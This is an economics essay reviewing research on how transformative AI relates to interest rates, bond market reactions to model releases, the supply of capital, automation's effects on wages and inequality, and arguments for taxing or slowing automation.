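Economists also disagree about how closely growth and interest rates are related in practice. Andrews and Farboodi report that Chow and his co-authors found a positive correlation across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. Several earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative relationship.

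### What happened to yields when labs released new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how interest rates changed when news about AI arrived, rather than whether rates were high or low. They first studied model releases from 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

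Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds followed the same pattern, so real rates fell too.

With so few events, the changes could be due to chance. To check this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates within each year. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, changes as large as the real ones appeared about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For a window of 30 days, they appeared 13% of the time. A second test, which allows one lab's release to influence the timing of another's, gave weaker results. More than half of the releases came in 2025, and their windows overlap a lot.

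The two economists sorted the releases by whether the expected date of general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier and did not change significantly around the 13 where it moved later. So good news about AI progress went with lower interest rates, the opposite of what one would expect if investors thought AI would make everyone richer.

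Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the result with a representative-household model, in which lower yields mean that the household expects slower growth or thinks an extreme outcome less likely. Extreme outcomes include extinction and abundance so great that nobody values an extra dollar. With γ = 2, the average release would have lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the Ramsey rule multiplies growth by γ. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would total 1.47 points, about three quarters of ordinary growth of 2% a year. It is difficult to believe that investors became this pessimistic about growth while AI was improving, and Andrews and Farboodi turn to other explanations.

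Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected bonds partly tests the explanation based on extreme outcomes. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction should move their prices in the same proportion. But around the releases, the price of long-term ordinary bonds rose relative to protected ones, which suggests that something else also changed, possibly expected inflation. The shift was only marginally significant, so this evidence is not conclusive.

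It is also unclear why bad news about AI didn't raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that their measure of news is too narrow. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, even the 13 disappointing releases raised the probability slightly on average.

### Adding risks that nobody can insure

A household's reasons for saving depend on its own future consumption, which can be much less certain than total consumption. Constantinides and Darrell Duffie worked out how this affects asset prices in *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers* (1996). Suppose each household's consumption grows by g on average, but each household also has good or bad luck, with permanent effects that it can't insure against. The luck cancels out across the population, so total consumption grows steadily.

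Bad luck raises the value of an extra dollar by more than good luck lowers it. With γ = 2, a household whose consumption turns out 20% lower values another dollar 56% more, while one whose consumption turns out 20% higher values it 31% less. If the two are equally likely, a dollar next year is worth about 13% more than it would be without the risk. Households therefore accept a much lower interest rate on their savings. When the shocks have a standard deviation of σ and follow a bell curve in percentage terms, the rule becomes

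r = ρ + γg − γ(γ+1)σ²/2.

The table shows the result for ρ = 1% and γ = 2.

| Growth of total consumption | No uninsured shocks | σ = 10% | σ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2% | −7% |
| 5% | 11% | 8% | −1% |
| 30% | 61% | 58% | 49% |

An economist who sees a real rate of 2% and assumes one household would infer that investors expect growth of 0.5%. If σ is 15%, investors actually expect growth of 3.9%. Every household in this model faces the same risk in proportion to its consumption, so they all value a bond equally.

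A small increase in uninsured risk could explain the fall in bond yields. If σ was 10% before a release, a rise to about 10.2% would lower the interest rate as much as the average release did, with no change in expected growth. Thirty such falls together would require σ to rise to 14%. Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty contributed little to the fall in yields, but they measured uncertainty about total consumption, which is a poor measure of the risks to individual households.

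Low rates are harder to explain when growth is explosive. Uninsured risk exists without AI, so only an increase in that risk can offset the effect of faster growth on interest rates. If growth starts at 2% and σ at 10%, σ would have to rise to about 17% to keep the rate at 2% when growth rises to 5%. If growth rose to 30%, σ would have to reach 44%. Every year, about one household in six would then permanently lose more than a third of its consumption relative to the typical household. Losses on that scale might occur for a year or two, but they could not continue for thirty years.

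However, automation may not spread its risks as evenly as the formula assumes. Suppose that each year 5% of households permanently lose half their consumption, and everyone else gains just enough to leave the total unchanged. The standard deviation of these changes is about 11%, so the formula gives a 4-point fall in the interest rate. The actual fall is nearly 10 points, because the rare losses are so large. Such losses resemble losing a career to a machine more than ordinary changes in income do, and the American wage data from the 1980s suggest that they do reduce consumption.

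### Whose consumption prices bonds

When some groups expect to gain and others to lose, they disagree about what a bond is worth. Suppose the owners of AI firms expect their consumption to grow by 25% a year and workers expect theirs to fall by 2%. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, owners would borrow at any rate below 51%, and workers would lend at any rate above −3%. If both could trade freely, workers would lend to owners until the two groups expected the same consumption growth and valued a bond equally. If owners can't borrow or don't want to, workers' savings have to go elsewhere, and the interest rate may stay close to the lowest rate workers will accept.

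In Caleb Maresca's model, different people hold different assets. The safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets, and the people who price safe bonds can consume less even as total consumption rises. Maresca concludes that economists should be careful about treating long-term yields as a forecast of transformative AI.

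In Chen's model of an AI singularity, the effect on the safe interest rate depends on whether ordinary investors or a representative household price bonds. The main version leaves out the outcome in which ordinary investors gain, so a singularity cuts their consumption by 25% while total consumption rises by 50%. With γ = 4, a dollar after the singularity is worth 3.2 times as much to them as a dollar without one. To a representative household that received all consumption, it would be worth only a fifth as much as a dollar without one. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, the possibility lowers the rate by about 2.1 percentage points when these investors price bonds, but would raise it by about 0.8 points if the representative household did.

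High AI share prices are just as ambiguous, because the buyers may be worried about AI rather than optimistic about it. In Chen's model, publicly traded AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before a singularity and 32% afterwards. Total dividends rise by half, so AI companies' dividends more than triple, while ordinary investors become poorer. Investors therefore buy AI shares partly as insurance. At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. If one singularity in five kills everyone, these figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because shares can't insure investors against extinction.

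Chen assumes the investors' loss, however. The model fixes the share of consumption they keep, whatever they own, so holding more AI stock doesn't make them better off after a singularity. Real investors could partly protect themselves this way. Taxes could also reverse the result. Suppose the government took 30% of AI owners' consumption after a singularity and gave it to ordinary investors, losing 15% of the money in the process. By Chen's formula, ordinary investors would consume about 11% more than before instead of 25% less, and the prospect of a singularity would raise interest rates. Long-term yields may therefore depend on how investors expect governments to share the gains, as well as on what they expect from the technology.

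Other explanations for the falling yields don't require anyone to become poorer. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a model by Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people who save much of them, which pushes interest rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good news about AI makes US government debt safer, because faster growth would improve the government's finances. If so, the price of insurance against a government default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of this.

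Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This suggests that ownership may matter. One possible explanation is that open models spread the gains more widely, so the people who price bonds expect a larger share, but no study has yet tested this directly against the alternatives.

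Defenders of the interest-rate argument can reasonably reply that if AI makes investment very profitable, firms will want to borrow, and their demand for funds should push rates up even if workers are saving out of fear. Anyone who could borrow at Maresca's near-zero rate and buy shares would expect to earn the difference, which in his model exceeds 20 percentage points a year. A gap that wide can last only if the people able to exploit it find the shares too risky or can't borrow enough. Chow and his co-authors also find that their conclusions hold in some models without full insurance.

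Interest rates were still lower than the technology industry's optimism would imply in March 2026, when Halperin discussed the puzzle in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Wachter and Wachter infer from technology firms' spending and industry forecasts that expected GDP growth is high but very uncertain. If one household owned both the firms and the bonds, it would have to expect fast growth when it built data centres and slow growth when it bought government debt. The investment and the interest rates are easier to reconcile if the people who expect to profit from the data centres are not the ones buying the bonds.

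## Who owns the capital: automation, wages and wealth

In a model with one household, the return on capital also determines who gains from automation. The Ramsey rule sets the long-run return at ρ + γg. If better machines push the return above this level, the household saves more and adds machines until the return falls back. At a given growth rate, it will eventually supply any amount of capital at the same return (perfectly elastic supply). Owners then have more capital but earn no more on each unit, so the gains from cheaper machines go to workers. Modellers rarely state this as an assumption, but it follows from having one household that lives forever do all the saving.

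### The same automation with plentiful and scarce capital

Take the task model with one kind of worker and equally weighted tasks. A worker can do one unit of any task in a year, and a unit of capital can do one unit of any automated task. Machines do a fraction α of the tasks. Let w be the yearly wage and R the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, which covers both the owner's return and depreciation. With equal weights, the cost of a unit of output is the geometric average of the costs of the tasks, R^α w^(1−α). Competition makes this equal to the price of output, which we can set to 1:

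R^α w^(1−α) = 1, hence w = R^(−α/(1−α)).

If R is 10% and machines do a third of the tasks, the wage is 0.1^(−1/2), or 3.16. If R stays at 10% and machines take over another sixth of all tasks, so that they do half, the wage more than triples to 0.1^(−1), or 10.

This requires a lot of new capital. Owners receive a fraction α of output and workers the rest, so RK/(wL) = α/(1−α), and capital per worker is

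K/L = [α/(1−α)] × w/R.

The capital stock is 15.8 before the change and 100 afterwards, so the household has to save enough to multiply it by more than six.

With α at one half, the wage w is 1/R and capital per worker is w/R, or 1/R². If capital per worker instead stays at 15.8, R must rise to 1/√15.8, or about 25%, and the wage is only about 3.98. Output per worker still increases by 3.21, from 4.74 to 7.95. But each of the 15.8 units of capital now earns about 15 percentage points more, so capital income rises by 2.40 and the wage by only 0.81.

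### Caselli and Manning's result

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that new technology raises the average wage under fairly general conditions, whatever tasks it affects. The paper assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, that markets are competitive, and that the interest rate doesn't change. It also assumes homothetic tastes, so one price index applies to everybody.

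With one good and one kind of worker, the proof is short. Wages are what remains of output after firms have paid for capital: wL = Y − (r+δ)K, where δ is the rate of depreciation. A small improvement in technology produces some extra output from the same inputs. Firms may respond by using more capital, but the last machine they add produces only as much as it costs, so it doesn't change what is left for workers. The whole gain goes to wages. If the interest rate changes as well, the result becomes

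change in total wages = extra output from the same inputs − K × change in r.

With many goods and many kinds of workers, the average real wage rises as long as investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In most data, investment goods have become relatively cheaper. AI could break this condition if it made chips far more useful for producing consumer goods without making chips easier to produce. Even then, at least one kind of worker must gain. If workers can move freely between occupations, pay differences between occupations stay fixed and all wages rise together.

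The longer 2017 version of the paper also considers what happens when its assumptions fail. If robots required a scarce rare earth, its owners could capture the gains. Wages could also fall if new technology weakened competition and let firms raise their prices further above cost. And if robots could do everything people do, labour would no longer be scarce, and in the long run wages and prices would both fall to zero. Caselli and Manning describe this outcome as total abundance, but they accept that their method does not show how an economy would get there.

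They treat a rising interest rate as hypothetical because the rate in standard models depends on impatience and growth, and they see no particular reason for technology to make people more impatient. But AI could raise growth. Even with a single household, if γ is 2, a permanent one-percentage-point increase in growth would raise R in the example from 10% to 12% and, for a given level of technology, lower the wage from 10 to 8.3.

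### Between a fixed and an unlimited supply

Most economists would place the supply of capital somewhere between the two extremes. The table repeats the example for different supplies.

| Growth in capital when R rises by 1% | R after automation | Wage after automation | Smallest cost saving that raises wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 3.98 | 78% |
| 1% | 18.5% | 5.41 | 53% |
| 3% | 14.5% | 6.92 | 31% |
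| 6% | 12.6% | 7.94 | 19% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 10.00 | Any saving |

The wage rises in every row because machines in the example are far cheaper than workers. At the start, a task costs 3.16 if a worker does it and 0.10 if a machine does. Many real technologies save much less. The last column shows the minimum saving on a task needed for automating it to raise the average wage.

To see where these thresholds come from, suppose machines do a third of all tasks and firms automate another 1% of all tasks. The labour share falls from 66.7% to 65.7%, a relative drop of 1.5%, so wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 1.5%. With a fixed capital stock, output grows by 1% times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the worker's cost to the machine's. That logarithm must exceed 1.5, so the machine must do the task for less than 22% of the worker's cost. If capital grows by ε% when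 R rises by 1%, the logarithm needs to exceed only 1.5/(1+ε).

"So-so" automation, which barely cuts firms' costs, hurts the average worker only when capital is in limited supply. In the long run, the supply of capital is not limited in a model with one household, so this harm cannot occur.

### How fortunes start and end

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) explain in *Uneven Growth* why capital might remain scarce. The households in their model have CRRA utility, equal patience and equal returns, but each year a household has a probability p of losing all its wealth and starting again with only its wages. The loss can represent an owner who dies without leaving a bequest, an heir who spends everything, or a business that becomes obsolete. The paper sets p at 4.5%, so a fortune lasts about 22 years on average.

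Until it suffers a loss, a household's wealth, including the value of its future wages, grows at the rate (r − ρ)/γ. Here ρ includes the chance of losing everything, which makes people discount the future more. Let W be total wages, so that future wages are worth W/r. In an economy without long-run growth, the capital stock is constant when new saving replaces what households lose:

[(r − ρ)/γ] × (K + W/r) = pK, hence r = ρ + pγ × rK/(rK + W).

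The last fraction is the capital share after depreciation. If p is zero, the return equals ρ, as it does with a single household. With p at 4.5% and γ at 2, each 10-point rise in this share adds 0.9 percentage points to the return. In a growing economy, the return also includes the Ramsey rule's γg.

The supply of capital slopes upward because households that have lost their fortunes must rebuild them out of wages. When automation makes capital more important relative to wages, households have to accumulate capital faster, which they do only if the return on saving rises. Part of the benefit of automation therefore goes to owners of capital as a permanently higher return.

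As in Gorman's exact case, total saving in this model doesn't depend on how wealth is divided among households. But replacing them with a single infinitely lived household would give the wrong long-run return, and so the wrong wages, because that household never has to start accumulating wealth again.

The same process determines how many very large fortunes there are. A household that has avoided a loss for t years has multiplied its wealth by e^((r−ρ)t/γ), and a fraction e^(−pt) of households have been that lucky. Putting these together, the fraction of households with more than m times their starting wealth is

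m^(−1/s), where s is the capital share after depreciation.

If s rises from 20% to 30%, the share of households with more than ten times their starting wealth rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 2,150. Economists call this pattern a Pareto distribution and s its tail index. A higher index means more income and wealth at the very top.

This differs from the familiar argument that a higher capital share increases inequality because the rich own most of the capital. Moll and colleagues calculate that this effect is small. In 1980 the top 1% of Americans received about 15.3% of capital income and 8.3% of labour income, so moving 1% of national income from wages to capital would have raised their share of all income by only 0.07 percentage points. Their actual share rose from 10% to 20% between 1980 and 2012, so ownership or wages must have become more concentrated.

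### Results for the United States

The simple version produces far too little inequality, with a tail index of about 0.2 compared with 0.54 for American incomes in 1980. Moll and colleagues therefore add risky investments. Only 6.6% of households can own business capital, and their returns vary unpredictably. Everyone else can only lend to these investors through safe bonds. Some investors then get rich quickly through several good years in a row.

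They use this version to study the automation of routine jobs between 1980 and 2014, when the capital share before depreciation rose from 34.5% to 42.8%. They attribute the entire rise to automation and assume people would cost 30% more than machines at the automated tasks. In the model, wages fall for workers below the 80th percentile. The loss is largest, about 10%, around the 25th percentile, while workers at the 95th percentile gain 7%.

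| Position in the income distribution | Change in income, Moll and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Below the median | −5% to −10% |
| 50th to 80th percentile | Roughly none |
| Between the top 1% and the top 0.5% | +20% |
| Top 0.1% | +55% |

With a representative household and the same initial distribution, incomes at every level rise by 10% to 18%. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the supply of capital and from who can build a fortune.

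The tail index rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about three quarters of the increase in American data. In a Pareto distribution, this means that the richest tenth of the top 1% increases its share of that group's income from 35% to 45%.

The simple version shows why average wages do so badly. The ratio of capital to output eventually rises by 25% with one household, in line with the capital share, but by only 15% when fortunes end. Output grows by 11%, but the average wage is 3% lower in 2020 and still 1% lower in the long run. If a task costs 30% more when a person does it, using a machine saves 23%, which is close to the point where automation stops raising wages when capital supply is as elastic as the paper assumes.

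Higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital could have produced much of the same result. In this model, they would raise returns and top incomes as much as automation does if they raised the after-tax capital share by the same amount. Moll and colleagues also acknowledge that inequality at the top rises far more slowly in their model than in the data, and that high wages contributed more to top incomes than the model implies. Their numbers are best read as an estimate of what automation could have done if it had caused the whole fall in the labour share.

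### AI and a different set of workers

The workers affected by AI may be better paid than those affected by the automation of routine jobs. In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) apply the model of Moll and colleagues to British data. The survey they use covers 28,588 employees. They classify the occupations with the highest exposure to AI, up to 30% of all hours worked, as exposed. More than 60% of workers in the top tenth of incomes are in these occupations, compared with fewer than 20% in the bottom tenth. The best-paid workers also own the most wealth and hold more of it in shares and other risky assets.

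Rockall and colleagues assume that AI will raise the capital share between 2014 and 2048 by as much as the share rose between 1980 and 2014. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 100 when one person has everything.

| | Change in wage Gini | Change in wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Routine automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 points | +6.89 points |
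| AI, replacing workers | −1.73 points | +7.18 points |
| AI, also making some workers more productive | −0.22 points | Similar rise |

AI narrows wage gaps because it displaces well-paid workers while higher productivity raises wages in other jobs. Many of the well-paid workers still gain overall, because their income from capital rises by more than their wages fall. If AI also makes them more productive at the tasks they keep, most of the reduction in wage inequality disappears.

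The wealth result is less informative about AI than the wage result. Routine automation and AI affect very different workers, yet they increase wealth inequality by nearly the same amount in the model because Rockall and colleagues assume the same effect on the capital share and the same limited supply of capital for both. If AI changed the capital share less, or if saving responded more, wealth inequality would rise less. Workers in the model also can't change occupation or become unemployed, so the wage figures apply to a world where retraining is very difficult.

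In an extended version, firms decide how much AI to adopt. They adopt more because replacing expensive workers saves more money, and both output and wealth inequality rise further. A 15% tax on capital would then reduce the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but also reduce output by 26.9%.

In Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, households move between low and high skill at random and can protect themselves only by saving. The paper compares an economy without automation to one where firms choose how much to automate, under two sets of assumptions:

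| Long-run change from automation | Unfavourable assumptions | Favourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | −20% | +63% |
| Output | −22% | +44% |
| Consumption | −51% | +18% |

In the unfavourable case, automation makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move up and makes old equipment obsolete, so that depreciation rises from 6% to 19% of the capital stock a year. No one has measured either effect, and Bayraktar presents the cases as scenarios, not estimates. Reversing the effect on skills while keeping the same amount of automation nearly doubles consumption, from 0.61 to 1.16. Automation can therefore shrink the capital stock in this model, but only under strong assumptions.

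The favourable case is more informative about a representative household. Total consumption rises by 18%, but low-skilled people with little wealth consume about 17% less than similar people would without automation, because their wages fall and they own almost no capital.

The return on capital also falls in this case, whereas it rises in Moll and colleagues' model. One likely reason is that high-skilled workers' pay rises from 1.7 to 4.3 times that of low-skilled workers, so households save more in case they lose their skills. Automation can therefore increase the supply of capital as well as the demand for it. Moll and colleagues, citing work by Ludwig Straub, mention that automation may also increase the supply by moving income towards people who save a larger share of it.

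### When some owners earn higher returns

These households would accumulate wealth more similarly if they all earned the same return, which is also a condition for exact aggregation. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that they don't. Drawing on Thomas Piketty, they say that the capital of the rich grows faster partly because the rich save more, but mainly because large fortunes earn higher returns. Piketty's evidence is that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. They report his explanation that large funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. Universities aren't households, and the larger funds may have taken more risk, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

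Even a modest difference in returns matters over a long period. If one investor earns 8% a year and another earns 5%, and both reinvest everything, the ratio of their fortunes quadruples in 50 years. This has a limited effect on living standards as long as most income comes from work. Under full automation, almost all income would come from capital. Trammell and Patel think inequality would then probably keep rising, with the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors owning nearly everything.

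Their argument also removes the reason workers gain in the one-household model. According to Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, a summary of an interview with Trammell, full automation makes capital and labour gross substitutes, so adding capital reduces labour's share of income. In the worked example, workers benefit from more machines because people still have to do half of the tasks. If machines could do every task as well as people, a worker would earn no more than the cost of a machine doing the same work, however much the household saved.

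Inequality of ownership would then depend heavily on whether fortunes still ended. In the simplest version of Moll and colleagues' model, longer-lasting fortunes don't by themselves thicken the top tail of the wealth distribution, because the extra saving lowers the return. That result requires everyone to earn the same return. If the largest fortunes earned higher returns and lasted longer, the gap between them and other people's wealth would have more time to widen.

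### How quickly capital can catch up

Moll and colleagues assume that a one-percentage-point rise in the return eventually increases the capital stock by about 50%. At their starting value of R, 11.5%, a 1% rise in R therefore increases capital by roughly 6%, twice the response in the main version of Anthropic's scenarios for 2030. They call this assumption conservative because much of the evidence suggests that the supply of capital is less elastic. A model can therefore let saving respond strongly to the return and still reach a very different result from a model with one household.

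Data on returns are consistent with a limited supply of capital. Safe interest rates in America fell by about three percentage points between 1960 and 2020, but three measures of the return on business capital rose by one to two points between 1970 and 2020. If the supply of capital had been perfectly elastic, automation alone would not have raised this return permanently. However, the measures include any profits from weak competition, so scarce capital may not explain all of the rise.

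Foreign saving makes the supply of capital more elastic for a single country. In the worked example, a small country could borrow the missing 84 units of capital per worker at the world interest rate, and wages could reach 10 as soon as the machines were in place. Foreigners would then own 84% of its capital. The country's workers would gain as the one-household model predicts, but much of the new capital income would go abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes a similar problem for countries that host foreign-owned capital, where ownership gradually moves abroad, beyond the reach of a wealth tax on residents.

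The world as a whole can't borrow, so if AI raises the demand for capital everywhere at once, countries compete for the same saving and the interest rate rises for all of them. Heavy borrowing by a large economy such as the United States would also push up the world rate. Moll and colleagues mention a glut of world saving as one reason for the fall in safe rates, yet the return on American business capital rose despite that glut.

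Even with a single household, the adjustment takes decades. Suppose that in the example capital depreciates by 5% a year and the economy invests a quarter of its output, just enough to maintain 100 units of capital per worker. The wage starts at 3.98 and approaches 10, but half of the gap remains after 28 years:

| Years after automation | Wage | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.98 | 25% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 19% |
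| 20 | 6.3 | 16% |
| 50 | 8.3 | 12% |

A household with γ = 2 and ρ = 5% would invest more while returns were high, but near the end it would still need about 17 years to close half of the remaining gap.

Automation is also unlikely to stop after one step. If machines did two thirds of the tasks instead of half, the long-run wage would be 100, but reaching it would take 2,000 units of capital per worker, more than 120 times the original amount. Wages can stay far below their long-run level for as long as automation advances faster than people can build machines.

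A model of AI that covers the next ten or twenty years should treat the supply of capital as limited, even if it has only one household, and its results should include the transition as well as the final state. Over half a century or more, the one-household model's prediction about average wages becomes more plausible, provided that people are still needed for some tasks, markets remain competitive, and families or institutions preserve most of their wealth. The prediction might hold much sooner in a small country that can borrow freely, though foreigners would own much of its capital.

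## Job loss, missing insurance and the case for slowing or taxing automation

If wages can stay far below their long-run level while automation advances, a government might consider slowing automation. In a model with one household, the government has no reason to do so unless the market fails in some other way, because the household that loses wages also owns the firms that no longer pay them.

Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 a year and a machine that does the same work costs 80. The firm replaces the worker and earns 20 more. If the worker finds another job at 100, the representative household, which receives both wages and profits, is 20 better off every year. If the search takes a year, the household loses 100 once, but at a 5% interest rate an extra 20 a year is worth 400. The household therefore wants the firm to install the machine as soon as this is profitable, and a planner acting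 for the household would choose the same amount of automation as the market.

This also requires the wage to equal what the worker's time is worth, and taxes can make the two differ. According to Wossnig, taxes take about a third of what it costs to employ someone in rich countries. A worker who costs 100 therefore takes home about 67, and may be willing to work for that amount. If a machine that costs 80 replaces this worker, who then stays at home, society has spent 80 to free up time worth 67, which would be a loss even if society were a single household. Acemoglu and two co-authors argued in 2020 that the American tax system has encouraged too much automation in this way. The obvious remedy is to tax workers and machines more equally.

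A single household also automatically discounts the future at the same rate as the firm it owns, and nobody has to compensate it for a lost job. Real workers often own no part of the firm that replaces them, and many can't borrow while they look for other work.

### Workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) study an economy with two occupations, only one of which firms can automate. Workers in that occupation have to wait for a chance to move to the other one. They may spend time unemployed or retraining on the way, and they are permanently less productive afterwards because some of their skills don't transfer. They can't insure against automation or sell their small share in the firms, but the main results also hold if displaced workers own no shares.

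A displaced worker's income falls and later partly recovers. The worker wants to borrow against the recovery, but no one will lend enough. Firms discount their profits at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who still have savings.

Suppose more automation would lower a displaced worker's income by 10 this year and raise it by 12 next year. At a market rate of 5%, next year's 12 is worth 11.4 today, so the change benefits a worker who can borrow at that rate. They could borrow 10 to replace the lost income, repay 10.5 next year and keep the remaining 1.5. A worker who can't borrow has to cut consumption now. If γ is 2, the rate of impatience is 4% and this worker expects to consume 12% more next year, the Ramsey rule gives a personal interest rate of 1.04 × 1.12² − 1, or 30%. At that rate, next year's 12 is worth only 9.2 today, less than the 10 lost, so the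 change makes the worker worse off.

Correcting the resulting inefficiency can help displaced workers without hurting anyone else. Firms add machines until the last one just breaks even at the market rate, for example by costing 10 now and returning 10.5 next year. People with savings lose nothing if the firm leaves that machine out. But if its costs and returns affect a displaced worker's income, the worker gains, because at the worker's discount rate of 30% the 10.5 is worth only 8.1 today, less than the machine's cost. Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government can achieve such a gain, with nobody else losing, by combining a tax on automation with labour-market programmes. They also show that the best policy slows automation only while workers are changing occupations and doesn't alter its long-run level.

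Beraja and Zorzi estimate the size of the effect by fitting a richer version of the model to American data, including wages by occupation since 1980. This version has unemployment benefits and progressive income taxes, so displaced workers already receive some help. Half of the transition takes 16 years without a new policy and 22 years under the best policy. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

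| Group | Change in welfare, as a share of consumption | Equivalent for someone who consumes $50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in the automated occupation | +0.80% | +$400 |
| Other workers | −0.19% | −$95 |
| New generations | −0.08% | −$40 |
| Everyone | +0.20% | +$100 |

Some groups lose because this version maximises a weighted total of everyone's welfare. The weights remove any preference for redistribution, so the 0.20% gain comes from efficiency alone. The gain is small and its size is uncertain. In a working paper with the same title, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) had reported a gain of 4%.

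The estimate also applies to fairly mild automation. The tax closes more than half of the welfare gap between the two groups of workers, so the initial gap was less than 2% of consumption. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, by contrast, cognitive wages fall by 11.5% and unemployment reaches 11.9%. More workers would then run out of savings at the same time, but delaying automation would also postpone larger gains. We can't determine from the calibrated model which effect would be larger.

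A representative household would reject a tax that slows automation. It receives the displaced workers' lost income as profit, never runs short of cash and discounts everything at the market rate, so it would bear the cost of the delay without any benefit.

### The layoff trap

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a different reason to tax automation that doesn't depend on borrowing. Workers who lose their jobs buy less from every firm, not just their former employer. A firm that automates therefore keeps the whole cost saving but bears only a fraction of the lost sales.

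In the model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income in the sector. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Fitting AI into a firm's work also becomes more costly as the firm automates more, at a rate k. Each firm automates until its saving no longer covers this cost plus its own share of the lost sales. If all the firms decided together, they would count the full loss. The shares of tasks they would automate are

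(s − ℓ/N)/k when firms decide separately, and (s − ℓ)/k when they decide together.

Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI costs 40, a saving of 60. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half of their income in the sector, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. With seven firms, each loses only 5 in sales for every task it automates. If k is 100, each firm automates 55% of its tasks, although 25% would maximise their joint profit. Compared with no automation, profit per task is 1.4 lower at 55% and 3.1 higher at 25%. Workers and owners would therefore both be better off with less automation. Promises to automate less don't help, because each firm's most profitable choice is 55% whatever the others do.

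Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies. In the numerical example, they would have these effects:

| Policy | Tasks firms automate | Tasks that would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 25% |
| Universal basic income, or a tax on profits | 55% | 25% |
| Firms pay all their profits to workers | 51% | 25% |
| Retraining that raises recovered income from 30% to 60% | 57% | 40% |
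| Tax of 30 on each automated task | 25% | 25% |

A universal basic income raises sales by the same amount however much a firm automates, so it doesn't change the firm's choice. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of any profit, so the most profitable choice stays the same. The tax on automated tasks works because it equals the 30 in sales that the other six firms lose for each automated task. If displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs than before, η would be above 1, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy.

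The model covers one period and one sector. In the basic version, wages are fixed, owners spend none of their profits in the sector, and the money firms pay for AI never comes back as sales. The problem shrinks if owners do spend profits there. If fitting AI into the work costs nothing, the problem disappears once owners spend at least ℓ/s of their profits in the sector, which is 58% in the example. With the fitting cost included, automation falls only from 55% to 51% when owners spend half their profits there.

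That last result is weaker than it looks, because it treats the fitting cost as money that nobody earns. Somebody receives every part of the 100 that the firm used to pay the worker. The AI supplier gets 40, and the owners and the people who install the AI share the other 60. If together they spent 35% of the 100 in the sector, they would replace all the lost sales. Whatever they save, others can borrow and spend, for example on building data centres. In the extreme case of a representative household, replacing wages with profits doesn't change total spending.

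A November 2026 revision of the paper makes the more limited claim that the effect can survive in general equilibrium when there are adjustment frictions. In general equilibrium, all markets adjust together, so other sectors, interest rates and wages respond to the lost spending. The trap depends on how slowly they respond. If owners save more than the workers did and interest rates can't fall far enough to turn the extra saving into investment, total spending drops for a while. A central bank or government can counter a general shortage of spending directly, without discouraging automation.

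The economist Brian Albrecht argues that prices matter too in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a widely read Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs cause a spiral of falling demand. He says that GDP can't rise while every kind of spending falls, and that when supply goes up, prices fall and people buy more. His point about prices also applies to Falk and Tsoukalas, though he wasn't responding to them. In their basic model, a machine produces exactly as much as the worker it replaces, so automation leaves output unchanged, and when spending falls, customers get the same goods for less money. Part of what firms lose is therefore a gain to their customers, which a calculation of wages and profits in money terms leaves out.

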